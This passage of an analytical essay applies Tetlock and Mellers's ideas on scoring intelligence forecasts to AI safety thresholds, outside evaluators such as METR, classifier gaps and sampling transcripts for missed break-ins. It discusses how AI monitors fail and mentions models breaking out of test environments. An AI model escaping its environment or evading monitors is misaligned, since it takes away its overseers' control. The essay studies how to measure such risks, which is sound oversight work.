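First, agency heads would meet privately with politicians of both parties and agree that judging forecasts by hindsight is misleading. Second, the agencies would state their forecasts as numbers, score them, show the scores to Congress and the White House, and use them to learn which kinds of hiring and training work. Third, people who disagree about a country would agree beforehand on which events would count against each view.

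Tetlock and Mellers illustrate the third step with China. One camp thinks China's aims are defensive, and the other thinks it wants to expand. They agree that if the Chinese navy claims islands more aggressively than the first camp expected, that camp will lower its confidence, say from 90% to 75%. That cuts its odds from 9:1 to 3:1, which implies that such behavior is three times as likely from an expansionist China as from a defensive one. Without the agreement, either camp can explain away almost anything. The CIA and the Energy Department could have done the same for Iraq's aluminum tubes by agreeing that an exact match with a known rocket would count heavily against the centrifuge explanation.

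### Why a score might raise skill

Analysts who expect blame tend to defend what they have already written or write what their readers want, and neither habit makes them better at reading evidence. Tetlock and Mellers expect analysts who know they will be scored to put the same effort into criticizing their own methods. They plot two analysts, one who fears false alarms and one who fears misses, and move both to a higher ROC curve. Each still fears the same error, but both get more hits with fewer false alarms, so neither hawks nor doves have a reason to object.

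This could happen without any new spies or satellites, because some of an analyst's errors come from inconsistency. If the watcher with a d′ of 1.5 judges so erratically that he adds as much random variation as the evidence already contains, his d′ falls to 1.06, and at a false-alarm rate of 6.7% he catches 33% of threats instead of 50%. If four such analysts judge each case separately and average their answers, d′ recovers to 1.34 and they catch 44% at the same false-alarm rate.

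The choice of score matters because an often-suggested measure, an analyst's "batting average" (the share of calls she gets right), encourages false certainty. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012) show why in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*. If an analyst in early 2012 thinks Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, has a 60% chance of lasting the year, she can expect 0.6 points for flatly predicting that he will stay. She can expect only 0.52 if she honestly divides her forecast 60–40 and earns points in proportion.

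The Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since the 1950s, avoids this by squaring the gap between the forecast and what happened. Lower scores are better. The honest analyst can expect a score of 0.24, and the one who claims certainty can expect 0.40.

Because such scores weigh overestimates and underestimates equally, Tetlock and Mellers suggest that agencies also offer their overseers versions weighted by how much each error matters. Analysts themselves should be scored without these weights. If a miss counted 99 times as much as a false alarm in the squared score, an analyst who believed a threat was 1% likely would get the best expected score by reporting 50%. The weights belong in the decision about when to warn. Tetlock and Mellers likewise argue that officials who find even a 1% risk intolerable should make that case in public and not press analysts for higher estimates.

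They also see why politicians might prefer the blame game. Nobody in office wants to say how many false alarms they would accept to avoid missing a radiological attack on an American city, and a politician who claims zero tolerance for such a miss is literally asking for endless false alarms.

### What the agencies adopted instead

According to a research note from National Intelligence University (NIU), the agencies' own university, September 11 and the Iraq estimate led Congress in 2004 to require reviews of analysts' work, and in 2007 the agencies turned that requirement into a set of writing rules, Intelligence Community Directive 203. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published the current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), and has amended it since.

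Under the directive, analysts must describe how reliable their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives, and explain any change from earlier judgments. They must express likelihood in set phrases, such as "likely" for 55–80% and "very likely" for 80–95%, and may not put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence. They also may not "avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong", a rule aimed at a threshold that rises after blame.

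Some of this would have helped in 2002, because analysts who raised the estimate of Iraq's chemical stockpile fivefold would have had to explain why in writing. But the scale's lowest phrase, "almost no chance", covers everything from 1% to 5%, so an official who would act at 2% can't tell from it whether the threat is above or below that line.

Reviewers grade reports against these standards, and the directive does not require anyone to check the judgments against events. Tetlock and Mellers call this approach process accountability, and they set out a fair case for it. Analysts can't control events, and people game scores. Division managers at H. J. Heinz who earned bonuses only if profits rose each year shifted the timing of shipments to make sure they did. Analysts could likewise raise their scores by adding easy questions. The argument against process accountability is that its rules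 turn into ritual, and analysts spend their effort on looking rigorous.

Tetlock and Mellers favor trying mixtures of the two. In 2011 they also proposed checking whether analysts whose supervisors rate them highly for following the rules are more often right. This would take little work, since the agencies already hold the ratings. The agencies do not seem to have published such a check.

The training that accompanies the rules has the same gap. Analysts learn "structured analytic techniques", procedures meant to counter biases such as overconfidence, but Tetlock and Mellers found no evidence that these have the effects the courses assume. A general warning against overconfidence may do harm because, like blame, it moves people in one direction without anyone measuring where they started. It pushes every analyst toward 50%, including those who are already underconfident, as the Canadian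 forecasters were.

The best-known technique is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which analysts use a grid to compare each piece of evidence with every explanation. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested it in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018). Analysts who had just learned and used the method were slightly less accurate than colleagues from the same intake who had not. But adjusting each analyst's probabilities afterwards so that they added up to 100%, and then averaging across analysts, cut the error by 61%.

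### People who kept score

In one of McClelland's two examples from other fields, Dutch weather forecasters spent a year learning to give probabilities, and then heard that they had been setting them too high. By the end of the second year their accuracy had improved markedly. This is good evidence that feedback can correct a bias, but weaker evidence that it can improve discrimination, because forecasters whose probabilities are too high can score better just by lowering them all.

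The other example is a voluntary system in which American hospitals counted infections the same way and compared their rates. Bloodstream infections in the intensive care units of participating hospitals fell by 31–43% in the 1990s. McClelland credits the scorekeeping, but he gives no figures for hospitals that stayed out, and other things also improved in those years. He particularly recommends that the intelligence agencies copy the system's confidentiality, which let hospitals report bad numbers without public shame.

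The largest test was a forecasting tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the intelligence agencies' research arm. University teams forecast the answers to nearly 500 questions about world events. Tetlock and Mellers led one team, the Good Judgment Project, and recruited thousands of volunteers. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the project beat IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and that IARPA then dropped the other teams. An hour's tutorial on probability improved forecasters' accuracy by about 10% for the rest of the year.

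*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers, 2021) found that training, teamwork and picking out the best forecasters improved the tournament forecasts largely by making them less erratic. In terms of the earlier example, that raises d′ instead of only moving the threshold.

The tournament did not test the central claim that agencies would improve if they replaced blame with scoring. IARPA scored everybody, including the control group, so the results show that training and teamwork help people whose forecasts are already scored. The volunteers also had no careers at stake and no minister waiting for an answer.

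### Lines drawn in advance

AI companies have adopted part of the proposal. Their safety frameworks specify in advance which abilities, such as giving serious help with making a biological weapon, require stronger safeguards. Writing thresholds down makes changes visible, since anyone can compare versions, but does not prevent them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In May 2025, about a week before first applying its security standard to a model, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

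Both companies announced these changes publicly, which is more than the agencies did in 2002. But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, its maker would change the threshold or get around it. He also expects companies to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically had not. If he is right, the threshold in practice is the staff's judgment, and outsiders can't see when that changes.

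Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows that a written threshold can still leave doubt about whether it has been crossed. The public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. The evaluator METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

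A threshold set at a particular speed doesn't specify how sure anyone has to be that the speed has been reached. If the estimate is 1.97, with normally distributed uncertainty and a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is 46%. Anthropic's view that the estimate was probably too high would lower that chance, but an early warning ought to sound well below even odds. Under the reversed burden of proof that Anthropic applied to biology in 2025, this much doubt would have counted as crossing the threshold.

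Written thresholds also become outdated. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic's best tests of research ability no longer distinguish its newer models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Once every model passes a test, a threshold based on it can't separate more capable models from less capable ones.

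### A second reader

Outside evaluators can check whether a company applies its own threshold. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, office space and access to its internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argued that evaluators need expertise and independence, including no shares in the company they assess. The next month, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four groups can publish independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential material and ask for delays.

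METR had previously worked under weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report for METR using only that report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Under the new access, METR saw far more evidence but could publish less of what it saw. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR was free to publish its conclusions and disclose the redactions, so readers know how much they are taking on trust, whereas readers of the Iraq estimate did not know that "multiple sensitive sources" meant mostly one man.

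A second reader with the same evidence is useful, as Australia's two agencies showed, but an outsider does not necessarily have the right threshold. A company loses sales when it raises an alarm, and an evaluator probably loses more reputation from a miss than from a false alarm, so they may err in opposite directions. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to weigh it. METR and Anthropic could apply Tetlock and Mellers's third step by each writing down, before the next report, what measurement would change their minds. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a related point from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, that repeatable tests matter as well as access.

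### Counting what raised no alarm

Calculating a hit rate requires counting misses as well as alarms. Incident reports supply some of the misses, but only those that somebody noticed and had to report. A California law of September 2025 required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Its definition of these incidents mostly covered events that had already injured or killed someone, so a break-in during a test that hurt nobody might not count. Such near misses are the most useful to count because they are more common than injuries or deaths.

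Other misses come to light only if someone checks the cases that raised no alarm, because a classifier can be silent either when there is nothing to find or when it isn't working. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, and made its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons less favorable.

Reading a random sample of the cases that raised no warning could help keep a threshold steady, but when threats are rare the sample has to be huge. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for break-ins, its first pass set aside about 472 million. If someone read 10,000 of those and found nothing, the rate of missed incidents could still be as high as 0.03%, or about 140,000 transcripts. To rule out a rate of one in 23,500, the rate in Anthropic's hacking tests, someone would have to read about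 70,000 without finding a missed incident.

Two methods take less work. Reviewers can take most of the sample from just below the cut-off, where misses are most likely, and correct for this in their calculations. They can also plant cases with known answers. Airport security services do this by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, which gives a weekly hit rate for each screener. A daily planted test would probably have exposed Anthropic's gap long before eleven months had passed. But planted cases only measure skill at finding the kinds of threats someone thought to plant, and in 2001 few people would have included a plan to fly airliners into buildings.

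### Too rare to score?

Analysts' probabilities can be checked across many forecasts, even if no two concern the same thing. If analysts make hundreds of forecasts at 10%, about one in ten should come true. Intelligence officials object that they deal with unique events, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union, for which no probability can be proved wrong. An event given a 10% chance may have been the one in ten. Tetlock and Mellers accept this for any single forecast, but not for a large set of them.

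That reply works less well for catastrophes, because there may be none in the sample. If threats make up 1% of cases, a forecaster who always says zero gets a Brier score of 0.0100, and one who always gives the correct 1% gets 0.0099, so ignoring the threat barely changes the score.

Forecasters can be scored on smaller events that happen before the one they are warning about. In the winter of 2002–3 the agencies could have put a probability on finding weapons at each Iraqi site before the UN inspectors arrived, and a few weeks of empty searches would have shown how far off those probabilities were. With AI, people can forecast whether the next model will break out of a test environment, or how many novices will finish a laboratory task with its help.

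Skill at short-term questions may not carry over to predicting disasters. Tetlock and Mellers warn that the best methods for those questions may not be the best for rare upheavals, that forecasters who do well on one topic do only somewhat better on others, and that both experts and statistical models are bad at predicting turning points. A warning can also be scored as wrong because it helped prevent the event. If the FBI had arrested the hijackers in August 2001, a forecast of the attacks would have been counted as a false alarm.

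Checking whether a threshold has moved is much easier than checking whether it is right, and it doesn't require a catastrophe. Suppose analysts judge a hundred harmless cases, and a year later others of equal skill judge the same hundred without knowing the answers. They would raise about 7 alarms at the watcher's stricter threshold and about 31 at the more lenient one, a gap that chance is very unlikely to produce. With ten real threats, they would raise about 5 and 8 alarms, a gap that chance could easily produce. A company could run its AI monitor on the same set of cases every night.

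### When the threshold should move

A steady threshold can still change, since a disaster can be real evidence of how common a threat is or how much harm it does. Tetlock and Mellers see value in aligning analysts' thresholds with what their organization wants, as long as nobody mistakes this for better forecasting. They add that analysts who think the thresholds shift with political fashion may stop thinking hard, because conforming is an easier way to get ahead.

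Anyone who moves a threshold after a disaster should have to state which number has changed, the base rate or the harm done by an error, and by how much. In the first days nobody knows, and it can be sensible to move the threshold too far on purpose if the change is temporary. On September 11 the Federal Aviation Administration ordered every civilian aircraft over the United States to land, and two days later it began to let them fly again. Officials could set a review date for a watchlist rule or a filter setting, and on that date ask whether the reason for it still holds.
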